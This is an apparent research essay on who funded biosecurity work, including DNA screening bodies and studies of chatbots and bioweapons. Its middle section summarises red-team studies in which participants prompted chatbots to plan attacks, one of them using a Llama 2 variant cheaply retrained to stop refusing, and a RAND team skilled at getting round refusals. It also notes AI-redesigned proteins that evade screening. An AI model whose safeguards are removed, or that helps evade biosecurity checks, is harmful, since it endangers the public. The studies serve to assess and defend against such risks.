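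Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival. Baum and colleagues do not include Tallinn or the fund among the donors they thank, so Tallinn and the fund were probably not important to SecureDNA in its early years.

The Good Forever Foundation was an intermediary for Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy gave it $200,000 in 2021 for projects on pandemic preparedness and Covid-19. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy invested another $4,905,066 over two years for the foundation to pass on to promising biosecurity projects. Most of the investment went to Alvea, a vaccine start-up in which Open Philanthropy had already invested, according to Open Philanthropy's *Good Forever — Regranting for Biosecurity Projects*.

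Regranting can bring in people who know of projects the original funder has missed. Here it did so to a limited extent at best, since more than half of the money went to a company Open Philanthropy already knew. Adding Good Forever's grants to Open Philanthropy's would also count these dollars twice.

### The FTX Future Fund

FTX was the only new donor in these years that might have rivalled Open Philanthropy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million and possibly as much as $1 billion in its first year, according to Fortune (2022).

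By the middle of June the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Thirty of them, worth about $30 million, were for "biorisk and recovery from catastrophe". That was more than the fund had given to AI, at about $20 million, and over two-thirds of what the Sloan Foundation's biosecurity programme had spent in ten years. The fund described several of these awards:

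| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| HelixNano, a biotechnology start-up | $10 million, as an investment | Early trials of a vaccine against all variants of Covid-19 |
| SecureBio | $1.2 million | Hiring staff to work on DNA screening, early warning of outbreaks and protective equipment |
| Braden Leach, a recent law graduate | $175,000 | Biosecurity research at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security |
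| Justin Mares | $140,000 | Research on inactivating viruses with electromagnetic radiation |

It also funded better protective equipment and efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, including one by the Council on Strategic Risks. Two more applications from Esvelt were pending.

A third of the biosecurity money bought a stake in a vaccine company, and only the SecureBio grant clearly concerned DNA screening. The SecureBio grant was nearly as large as the group's first grant from Open Philanthropy, which was spread over three years. None of the biosecurity awards the fund described was for work on AI models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt.

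The fund chose its grants in three ways. Its staff picked some. It held an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 awards. It also gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to spend on projects they thought promising, subject to a quick check by the fund.

One of these people read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention that Leach had written as a law student. Leach had an offer from a law firm and needed to answer soon. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach chose biosecurity. This is the fund's own account, but it is specific and unusually good evidence that a grant changed what somebody did.

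The fund was less confident about the grants its staff had picked. It had expected that "the best ones would largely get funded anyway", and thought its experience had generally borne this out. Staff picks, including HelixNano, made up about $18 million of the $30 million for biosecurity. By the fund's own reasoning, much of its biosecurity money may have gone to projects that would have found another backer.

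The new money involved some of the same people as earlier funding. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, and the fund thanked colleagues there for their help. The open call was partly meant to attract founders from outside the field, but most of the applications that interested the fund came from people already working on its priorities or from the effective altruism community. Biosecurity was a partial exception, because the call brought in several projects on protective equipment and sterilisation that the fund said it might not otherwise have considered.

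### After the bankruptcy

Williams reported in *FTX Collapse Imperils Philanthropic Research Funding* that FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The Future Fund had awarded $160 million by the start of September, according to Fortune, but many awards were promises to pay in instalments. The fund's June figures do not separate money paid from money still owed, so they overstate what biosecurity groups received if any instalments were unpaid.

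Some recipients never got the rest of their money, and others risked having to return what they had received. Under American law, the people who manage a bankrupt company can sometimes recover its earlier payments, including gifts, to repay its creditors. Some researchers tried to return their grants before anyone could order them to, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). For a small nonprofit, having to repay a grant could be worse than losing a promised one, because it might already have spent the money on salaries.

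Bigger organisations could cope more easily with the loss of FTX money. ProPublica, an American news organisation still owed part of an FTX grant, told its staff that it would pay for the work from other resources. That would have been much harder for a group that had hired people relying on a single FTX award.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people and organisations that had lost FTX money, provided they worked on biosecurity, AI risk or building the community around long-term causes. It said it would judge them by the same standard as its other applicants. It did not promise to replace their losses or announce how much of the lost biosecurity money it would cover. As a result of the offer, some groups that had found in FTX an alternative to Open Philanthropy in the spring were applying to Open Philanthropy by the winter.

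In its 2023 guide for donors, Founders Pledge wrote that the collapse of FTX and the withdrawal of other funders had taken millions of dollars out of biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The claim deserves some caution because Founders Pledge was using the guide to ask for donations, and the outside reviewers, Snyder-Beattie and Monrad, both worked for funders in the field. Still, the size of the FTX awards makes it easy to believe.

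The pandemic had not produced a lasting group of new donors to take FTX's place. Tom Inglesby, the director of the Hopkins centre, told Founders Pledge that officials were tired of Covid and had even less interest in preparing for something worse. Founders Pledge thought many traditional philanthropists felt the same way.

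## Who paid for the first evidence on chatbots and bioweapons, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 AI became a central subject in biosecurity. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Congress that AI systems could already fill in some of the harder steps in making biological weapons, though "incompletely and unreliably", and might fill in all of them within two or three years. Biosecurity experts working with Anthropic had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay published that November, criticized the company for releasing its conclusions but none of the data behind them.

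The only evidence people could check came from a few small studies. Researchers around Kevin Esvelt, SecureBio's co-founder, wrote two of them, and RAND, a large American policy research organisation, wrote another. SecureBio and RAND had taken money from Open Philanthropy.

### Two exercises at MIT

The earliest study, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), took place during a class at MIT. People without a scientific background split into three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour, one computer and a choice of chatbots, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and had to get the chatbots to help them plan a pandemic. By the end of the hour, the chatbots had named several viruses that scientists already consider dangerous and outlined how someone might try to obtain them.

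The researchers concluded that chatbots would put pandemic viruses within reach of people with little or no laboratory training, once scientists identified viruses that could reliably cause a pandemic. The exercise could not support such a strong claim. No group attempted the task with only a search engine, so there was no way to tell how much the chatbots had added. The students could also search the web on their own devices, and they had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics. The researchers acknowledged some of these limits and called their work "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments".

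Soice and colleagues did not declare any funding. Two of the five authors, Emily Soice and Esvelt, listed SecureBio as an affiliation, and Esvelt also listed the SecureDNA Foundation. The group recommended that outside specialists test new models before release, that developers remove the most dangerous papers from their training data, and that companies screen all synthetic DNA. SecureDNA was already building a screening system, and SecureBio went on to test models for developers. The authors therefore had an interest in the recommendations, though they may well have founded these organisations because they believed in those measures.

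In October 2023 a larger group from the same circle published *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), a study of models with public weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and retrain it, and the developer can't take it back. The researchers compared Meta's Llama 2, released a few months earlier, with a version that other people had retrained to stop it refusing requests. That retraining had cost about $200, while the researchers estimated that training the original model from scratch would have cost millions.

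The 17 participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. They spent one to three hours asking both versions about obtaining a historical influenza virus, and could also search the web. The researchers told them to make their pretended bad intentions obvious, reasoning that Meta's version would then refuse almost everything, as a future model with near-perfect safeguards would. The researchers later checked the chat logs against a private list of the information a person would need.

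Meta's version nearly always refused to answer, while the retrained one nearly always tried. All but one participant found the retrained version much more helpful. Nobody collected all the necessary information, although one participant came close. The researchers recommended making developers who release weights liable for catastrophes their models help cause, and requiring them to carry insurance.

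This study did compare two versions of the same model. It is good evidence that people can remove a model's safeguards cheaply, but it doesn't show that either version was more useful than a search engine, because again everyone used a chatbot. Gopal and colleagues declared Open Philanthropy as their funder.

### RAND's controlled study

RAND published the first of these studies to include an internet-only group. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) recruited 45 people, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. They formed 15 teams of three and played attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for a biological attack.

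The main comparison involved 12 of the teams. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and one chatbot, and a third had the internet and a different chatbot. RAND did not name the chatbots, which were models available in the summer of 2023. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

RAND combined the biology and security scores by multiplying them and taking the square root (the geometric mean). A plan with 9 for security and 1 for biology therefore gets 3, rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give. The lower score is appropriate because an attack fails if either part of the plan fails.

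Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The 0.22-point difference was far from statistically significant. If chatbots had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough for a real attacker to carry out.

The other three teams tested the effect of different backgrounds. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and their plans ranked lowest and third-lowest of the 15. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round chatbots' refusals, produced the best plan, although only four experts scored it. RAND attributed that team's success in biology mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. The make-up of a team seems to have mattered more than access to a chatbot.

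RAND compared four internet-only teams with eight chatbot teams, too few to detect anything but a large effect. A rough calculation from the published figures shows that chatbots could plausibly have made plans anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. One of the chatbots also refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The result is therefore weak evidence about models with their safeguards removed, the kind the October study at MIT examined.

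Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND had probably overstated its conclusion, because the teams only wrote plans and did no laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues made a similar point and advised continued monitoring as models improved.

RAND attributed the funding to "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations". It did not name any of the supporters.

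### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

Open Philanthropy was one of RAND's largest private supporters at the time. In April 2023 it gave $5.5 million for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he chose. He used it for a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers needed, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million on the same terms, a grant that its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists under risks from advanced AI.

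Matheny also had discretion over a separate gift of $14 million, which he assigned to biosecurity research and training. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, recommended the gift. The three gifts total $30 million, almost twice what Open Philanthropy had given the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2017.

Tax filings point to a higher total once later gifts are included. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, gave RAND $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a summary of those filings. That is almost four-fifths of the $50 million in grants recorded for RAND between 2020 and 2024. RAND also does a lot of government contract work, which these filings leave out, so Good Ventures provided a much smaller share of its total income.

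Open Philanthropy said it made the April gift mainly because it had confidence in Matheny, who had worked in the White House and run the US intelligence agencies' research arm. It had given similar reasons for its first large grant to NTI.

Some of this money may have paid for the red-team study. The April gift created a fund for research of this general kind, and it arrived shortly before the summer when the chatbots used in the study were current. Mouton and colleagues thanked Matheny for emphasising the importance of work on AI and biological risks, and the director of RAND's technology and security policy centre for overseeing the group of projects that included theirs. Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million that Matheny allocated to that centre. But RAND had other supporters and its own income, and it has published nothing that shows which money paid for the study.

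### Politico's reports

In October 2023 the news organisation Politico began publishing articles about Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some fellows were already involved in talks about how Congress should regulate AI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain AI companies sooner.

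Bordelon also described the funder as tied to leading AI firms. Dustin Moskovitz, its main donor, owned a stake in Anthropic. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The stake was relevant to the dispute about public weights because Anthropic keeps its weights private, so limits on releasing them would burden Anthropic less than its competitors.

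Politico's December article was about RAND and President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023. According to Mouton and colleagues, the order required companies with the most advanced AI to test whether their systems could be used to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the results to the government. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), which summarised Politico's reporting, said RAND had played a critical part in drafting the order. Some RAND employees worried that the think tank had become a vehicle for effective altruism's ideas after taking Open Philanthropy's money, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an interview with Bordelon.

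RAND did not deny that it had helped. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that RAND exists to do research on important subjects and share it. Accounts differ on how much RAND contributed, and the Senate Commerce Committee set out both versions in a letter to RAND. RAND's spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the order's section on safety and security. RAND has also said that Matheny had no role in writing the order.

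According to the letter, which is hostile to RAND, the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress earlier in 2023. RAND was therefore promoting these ideas in public, as think tanks usually do. But according to Liberty Nation, a conservative outlet, an AI researcher told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" because it had proposed key provisions instead of only helping officials with their own.

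None of this shows that Open Philanthropy chose what went into the order. The October gift came too late to have paid for much of the drafting, though the April gift could have. Open Philanthropy says publicly that Matheny decided how to use the money. It may still have had a good idea of what he would do, since it gave his interest in the security risks of new technology as one reason for supporting him.

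The fellowships raise a similar question, because a funder that pays people's salaries may affect who gets to advise officials without telling anyone what to advise. Ben Buchanan, an AI expert who joined the Biden White House under a law that lets agencies borrow academics, later rejected the suggestion that outside donors had influenced him. He told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

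### "Propaganda or Science"

The most detailed criticism of the studies themselves came from 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had argued in a policy paper that some future models might be too dangerous to release with public weights. 1a3orn followed up every source the paper cited on biological risks.

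*Propaganda or Science* judged these sources on whether a chatbot gives people anything they could not easily find elsewhere, and whether lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If the main obstacle is laboratory skill or materials, a chatbot that explains the theory adds little danger. 1a3orn compared this with atomic bombs, where controlling uranium matters more than censoring physics textbooks.

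By these standards, 1a3orn found almost nothing of use. The companies gave no data to support their statements. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink 2023) included no experiment and left open whether chatbots taught people more than search engines did. The classroom exercise had no control group, yet several policy papers cited it as evidence that chatbots increase the danger. 1a3orn also examined the October study of Llama 2, which came out too late for the policy paper to cite, and found that it had no control group either.

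The essay then listed Open Philanthropy's grants to people and organisations in this chain of citations:

- about $1.4 million to SecureBio;
- $500,000 to Helena, a think tank whose biosecurity project had published a statement on AI;
- $77,000 to Jonas Sandbrink;
- at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, which had cited the classroom exercise;
- at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI.

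1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have sincerely wanted to know whether public weights were dangerous, and by bad luck funded experiments that could not answer the question. Or it had "got what they paid for", meaning studies good enough for a footnote in a paper that already favoured a ban. 1a3orn allowed that the truth might lie in between.

A co-author of the Llama 2 study replied under the essay, agreeing that a search-engine control would have made the study much more rigorous. The co-author said the team had considered one beforehand and decided against it, and accepted that the study did not show that current models with public weights significantly increased the risk. But the main argument was about future models, which would act more like a patient expert tutor than a search engine. On that view, it matters little that the facts are already online, because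 beginners often can't tell which ones they need.

Other readers pointed out that the policy paper had not called for a ban on existing models. In a footnote, it explicitly avoided claiming that they were already too risky. 1a3orn agreed that the distinction between current and future models deserved more attention, but replied that the paper had used evidence about current models to support rules that would start soon.

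### Whether the funding explains the weak studies

1a3orn was right about the missing controls, as the reply from one of the study's own authors confirms. The argument about funding is weaker. Adding RAND's study to the three works on chatbots that 1a3orn examined most closely gives this picture:

| Work | Internet-only group | Link to Open Philanthropy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | None | Two authors at SecureBio, a grantee | Chatbots make dangerous knowledge easier to obtain |
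| Sandbrink | No experiment | $77,000 grant to the author | Risks are possible but largely speculative |
| Gopal and colleagues | None | Declared funder | Releasing the weights of future models would be dangerous |
| Mouton and colleagues | Four of 15 teams | Large gifts to RAND, but no donor named for the study | No measurable effect on attack planning |

Every work in the table has some connection to Open Philanthropy, including the one with a control group, so the connection cannot by itself explain why the others lack controls. Open Philanthropy certainly paid for the Llama 2 study. The only evidence linking it to the classroom exercise is that it funded an organisation where two of the authors worked. The exercise would have cost very little, since it took an hour of an existing class.

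1a3orn wrote that nothing in the chain of research could have led to the conclusion that public weights were fine. RAND's study could have produced reassuring evidence, and it did. The study was not a response to the essay, since RAND had published its design earlier in the autumn, and Gopal and colleagues cited it. A commenter under *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the essay, noted that RAND and Gryphon Scientific were already writing up their results.

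RAND's result is therefore only moderate evidence against the charge that Open Philanthropy's money bought alarming conclusions. Open Philanthropy may not have paid for the study. Even if it did, RAND had a reputation to protect and plenty of other income, so it could publish an unwelcome result more easily than a small nonprofit that depended on one donor. The result was also only mildly unwelcome, since "no measurable effect yet" is a reason to fund more testing.

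Other evidence also counts against the charge. 1a3orn praised a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had also funded. The paper argued that developing a weapon is a far greater obstacle than learning the science. Another reader, who had worked for 18 months at an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded, could recall only one project that the funder had asked for. That is one anonymous person's experience, but it matches Open Philanthropy's stated preference for leaving the details to the people it supports.

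Open Philanthropy more likely chose people who already shared its concerns. Esvelt was warning about engineered pandemics before ChatGPT existed. Someone with that background might well think first of a quick exercise to alert others to a danger, rather than an experiment that could show there was none. The funder did not need to ask for a particular answer, but it could have asked for a control group. The author who replied to the essay did not explain why the team had decided against one, or say whether the funder played any part in the decision.

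Testing this explanation properly would require similar studies by people with no connection to Open Philanthropy, and there were few in 2023 and early 2024. AI companies were the obvious alternative funders, and OpenAI published its own report on the subject at about the same time as RAND. But companies have a direct interest in how dangerous their products appear, so their studies are not neutral either.

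### Later studies

RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, and 2026 models are far more capable. People also use them differently. The teams in RAND's study had only a chat window. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects biologists to send their questions to AI agents that run several specialised biology programs and explain the results in plain language.

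Researchers now use "uplift" for the difference between what people can do with a model and without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers uplift for beginners on biology tasks done at a computer, and cites the Llama 2 study. It comes closer to the question of what a beginner can do with a model than SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures what a model knows. But success at a computer doesn't show that a beginner would succeed in a laboratory, where they would also have to handle living material and notice when something has gone wrong.

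## IBBIS, Sentinel Bio and the later grants to NTI and Johns Hopkins, 2023 to 2026

Two newer funders began paying for work on DNA screening. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their charitable giving, gave money to start IBBIS, the Geneva body that took over NTI's screening software. Sentinel Bio, a fund that began work in 2024, later supported IBBIS too. Open Philanthropy kept funding NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, but its main 2023 grant to the Hopkins centre was about half the size of the previous one.

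### How Founders Pledge came to fund IBBIS

Founders Pledge says its members have promised over $10 billion to charity and donated more than $950 million so far. Its staff research charities and recommend some of them. Founders Pledge pays some grants from funds it manages. Others are "advised grants", which donors make on its recommendation.

NTI approached Founders Pledge in 2023 with the idea of an independent organisation to strengthen biosecurity norms around the world, according to Yang in *10 of Founders Pledge's biggest grants*. Founders Pledge then gave $3 million to start IBBIS. Yang's account is good evidence that the idea came from NTI, because Yang handles communications for Founders Pledge and was promoting its work, and so had more reason to credit Founders Pledge. The account also fits with a 2020 proposal for this kind of body from a working group that NTI had organised.

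The source of the $3 million is less clear. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* mentions "targeted grants" from its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund as part of its support for IBBIS, so individual members may have given the rest. Donors outside Founders Pledge may also have contributed. At the launch, NTI said it had secured money from "philanthropic donors" for IBBIS's initial operating costs, but did not name them.

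Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science* justifies the grant on the grounds that synthetic DNA was getting much cheaper, that terrorists could use it to make a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and that no country legally required DNA companies to check their orders. Founders Pledge trusted IBBIS to work on this partly because NTI's biosecurity programme, which it also recommended to donors, had developed the organisation. After interviewing experts and policymakers, it was also confident that IBBIS would focus on the most extreme biological risks.

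Much of that confidence came from IBBIS's director, Piers Millett. He had been deputy head of the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, an adviser to the World Health Organization, and a vice president of the foundation behind iGEM, a student competition in genetic engineering. Founders Pledge also praised his research on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had worried that NTI and the Hopkins centre gave such risks a lower priority than it did, but Founders Pledge did not have that worry about IBBIS, whose director had already argued for that priority in print.

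IBBIS had no track record, so the grant relied largely on confidence in Millett and NTI. Founders Pledge recommended unrestricted funding, averaging about $1 million a year, to help IBBIS launch and to pay for its first three years. This support may well have been necessary for the launch, but it left IBBIS to decide most of its own direction, including how much to spend on the screening software.

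### When IBBIS began

IBBIS has given its founding year as 2023 in some of its fundraising appeals and 2024 in another. Both are defensible, because setting it up took several steps:

- Founders Pledge made its grant in 2023.
- The Paris Peace Forum chose IBBIS that year as one of 10 projects, out of 70, to receive support from its members. IBBIS was then still an organisation that NTI was "helping to establish", according to NTI's *New International Biosecurity Organization Launched to Safeguard Bioscience*.
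- NTI launched IBBIS on 15 February 2024, at an event alongside the Munich Security Conference.
- The Swiss Official Gazette of Commerce, which publishes new company and foundation registrations, carried an entry on 20 June 2024. This is the earliest one listed in StiftungSchweiz's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) Foundation*.

The Swiss foundation therefore probably did not legally exist when Founders Pledge made the grant, or even when NTI held the launch. Unless Founders Pledge delayed the payment, another body, perhaps NTI, must have held the money at first. A search for 2023 payments to the Swiss foundation could easily miss the grant that started it.

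Three years of funding would end in 2026 if counted from the grant, or in February 2027 if counted from the launch. Either way, IBBIS needed new money by the end of 2026.

### The appeals of 2026

IBBIS sought that money partly through three appeals on the fundraising website Manifund. One was for the Common Mechanism, the free program that checks DNA orders, one was for a group that writes standards for such programs, and one was for persuading DNA companies to use the Common Mechanism.

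No donor had agreed to fund the software for the next year. IBBIS warned that without more funding it would put the software into maintenance mode in November 2026, which normally means keeping it available but doing little to improve it. Any amount below $206,000 would delay this by less than a year.

The software needs regular updates because AI can now redesign a dangerous protein so that it still works but screening programs may miss it. IBBIS released a new version in July 2026 and reports that it catches more than 97% of AI-redesigned proteins and can check DNA fragments as short as 50 letters. As design methods improve, a program that isn't updated will probably miss more of these proteins.

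The standards group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, works on detail missing from official control lists. A list may name a virus, but screening also requires knowing which parts of the virus's genome are dangerous and which also occur in harmless organisms. The consortium had classified over 1.1 million sequences by 2026. It has more than 30 member organisations, including the main association of DNA companies and the Frontier Model Forum. Membership fees bring in over $100,000 a year, but IBBIS had only enough money to sustain the consortium's current pace until the end of 2026.

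| Project | Lowest budget for a year | Highest budget for a year | What the lowest budget would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening software | $206,000 | $420,500 | One full-time developer, computing and some of IBBIS's overheads |
| Standards consortium | $162,500 | $539,800 | Some progress, and upkeep of existing standards until the end of 2027 |
| Adoption campaign | $100,000 | $265,000 | A new member of staff, but no travel or digital marketing |

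The highest budgets for the software and the consortium add up to about $960,000, close to the yearly average of the Founders Pledge grant. Because that grant was unrestricted, IBBIS had been able to develop the program without convincing a funder to support it specifically. As the grant ran down, the software had no dedicated donor.

IBBIS was asking for money, so it had a reason to make its position sound urgent. But its appeals are specific about staff, amounts and dates, and they include admissions that would not help it raise money, such as that it cannot make companies install updates.

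### What happened after the appeals

By August 2026 nobody on Manifund had pledged anything for the software, but IBBIS had also posted the appeal on Lightcone Commons and may have received pledges there.

The adoption campaign did better. The website grantmaking.ai funded a partnerships and adoption lead for six months, and donors on Manifund added some more. The new employee had worked for the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that campaigns against lead paint, and had experience persuading companies to adopt costly standards. Nobody at IBBIS had previously worked full-time on getting companies to screen, and IBBIS thought that fewer than 10 people in the world did.

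In the autumn IBBIS reported that the number of organisations considering, testing or using the software had grown by 21.43% in three months. It gave only percentages, but the smallest whole numbers that fit all of them are a rise from 28 organisations to 34, including from three to six in China. The number of users grew by 25%, "partly reflecting a low base effect", which could mean an increase from only four users to five.

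One new user, in Latin America, had built the program into its ordering system to check every order automatically. A large Chinese company with customers in over 100 countries had finished testing the program but had not yet adopted it. Adoption takes a median of seven months from first contact, and grantmaking.ai had covered only six months of salary.

Tessa Alexanian, who had led the software project since 2024, left for Sentinel Bio in November. IBBIS had chosen Manu Shivakumara, an engineer on the project, to succeed her. The White House released a national policy on DNA screening on 5 November, the day she joined Sentinel, according to Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They called the policy "a big step" towards their goals but said it left some problems open.

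It is unclear whether the software went into maintenance mode that month as planned. IBBIS did not mention maintenance mode in its autumn report and was still encouraging more companies to use the software.

### Sentinel Bio and its donors

Sentinel Bio is an American nonprofit that makes grants and does its own research on biosecurity. It began in 2024. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) described it as a fund "launching soon", and by November of that year Sentinel Bio was advising on a grant of more than $1 million.

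Sentinel's chief executive and co-founder, Claire Qureshi, came from global health. She had helped run partnerships at the vaccine company Novavax, including those for the international launch of its Covid-19 vaccine, according to Hertz Foundation's *Claire Qureshi, MBA*. Joshua Monrad also joined Sentinel. He was formerly at Effective Giving, one of SecureDNA's donors.

Sentinel Bio says it pools money from philanthropists in Asia, Europe and North America, and that these donors have no influence over its research or grants. If so, Sentinel's staff decide what to fund, as Open Philanthropy's do, but with money from several donors. Sentinel does not name the donors in that description, so outsiders cannot tell how many there are, whether one provides most of the money, or whether any also gives through Coefficient Giving.

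Sentinel also advises donors who make their own grants. In November 2024 it advised one to give the Hopkins centre $1,076,000 in general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*, which reproduces Sentinel's description. Sentinel did not name the donor but described them as "worried about future pandemics". Sentinel planned to work closely with the centre on safeguards for advanced biotechnology.

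Sentinel's promise about its pooled money doesn't show who decided on the Hopkins grant. A donor can refuse advice, or may have had the Hopkins centre in mind before asking for it. Counting the $1.08 million as Sentinel's own spending would be a mistake, although Sentinel may have been the reason the centre got it.

### Testing DNA companies with undercover orders

Sentinel paid for at least part of a project by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research association, to test how well DNA companies screen orders. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes the plan for 2024 and 2025. EBRC would first consult DNA companies, biosecurity experts, and police and security agencies about what to test. A team of biologists would then invent customers with different backgrounds, design sequences with different levels of risk, and send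 orders through the companies' normal ordering systems.

This would test every stage of screening. Testing only the software would miss a company that fails to notice a suspicious customer, or one that flags an order and then asks no further questions.

EBRC planned to publish the results without naming the companies. It wanted to measure how common screening was, find companies that needed help, and identify dangerous sequences that screening systems missed. The US president had also ordered the Department of Homeland Security to develop such tests, but EBRC said its project was entirely independent of the department. EBRC has not said how much Sentinel gave.

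### Sentinel's grants to IBBIS

In July 2025 Sentinel gave IBBIS $36,000 and promised to match companies' contributions to the standards consortium, up to $175,000. IBBIS had claimed over 80% of the matching money by 2026, bringing Sentinel's total for the two to more than $176,000. Sentinel made another grant to IBBIS in May 2026, but the amount is not public.

These grants were IBBIS's main new income in the year before its adoption appeal. They paid mostly for the consortium, advice to policymakers and work on international standards. Apart from small contributions to overheads, none of the money was for the software or for persuading companies to adopt it.

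Sentinel has therefore had some influence on what IBBIS can do, even if it never told IBBIS how to do its work. The matching grant gave the consortium a reason to recruit paying members, and the work Sentinel chose to support kept a source of income that the software lacked. Sentinel did value the software. Monrad and colleagues listed building it among the achievements for which Sentinel had hired Alexanian, and they expected progress on "tool development" in 2027. But they announced no money for the Common Mechanism.

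Sentinel also influences how others think about DNA screening. In June 2026 it published a strategy for the field with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The main targets for 2030 are:

- more than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, check both orders and customers;
- 90% of the companies correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

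IBBIS cited Sentinel's strategy in all three of its 2026 appeals to other donors. It argued that the 80% target requires software that is easy to adopt, and noted that the strategy names the consortium as a key organisation for setting standards. IBBIS had been working on screening software and standards well before Sentinel published the strategy, so Sentinel did not give it the idea for either.

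Monrad and colleagues write that researchers can now assemble genomes from very short pieces of DNA, so screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough. AI agents may also help attackers evade existing checks. Sentinel is responding with work on better detection methods and on screening shorter pieces, but Monrad and colleagues say they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less reliable.

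Sentinel has already started a separate programme on other points where an attacker might be stopped. It covers laboratories that do experiments for paying customers, automated laboratories, and suppliers of live pathogens and plasmids (small loops of DNA that biologists use to carry genes). This may be a sensible response to new evidence, but it leaves IBBIS financially vulnerable, because most of its recent income came from Sentinel and all three of its appeals were about DNA screening.

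### Open Philanthropy's later grants to NTI and the Hopkins centre

Open Philanthropy awarded NTI's biosecurity programme another grant in 2023, about when its three-year grant from 2020 was due to end. The new grant was partly for NTI's work on safeguarding DNA synthesis. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* lists the award but not the amount, so it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's funding for NTI rose or fell.

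NTI was setting up IBBIS at the time, so Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant may have paid some of the NTI staff who did that work. If so, Open Philanthropy contributed to IBBIS without appearing among its donors. IBBIS's own founding money came through Founders Pledge. NTI has since found other support, including a grant from OpenAI in 2026.

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded the Hopkins centre $10 million over three years for its work on biosecurity and reducing the risk of catastrophic pandemics. The grant announced in September 2019 had provided about $20 million, also over three years. The yearly average fell from about $6.7 million to $3.3 million, although Open Philanthropy had also been funding some of the centre's students through separate grants.

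Open Philanthropy did not explain the reduction. It may have had less confidence in the centre or wanted to spread its money more widely, or the centre may have found other donors. The gift Sentinel recommended in November 2024 would have replaced only about a third of one year's reduction.

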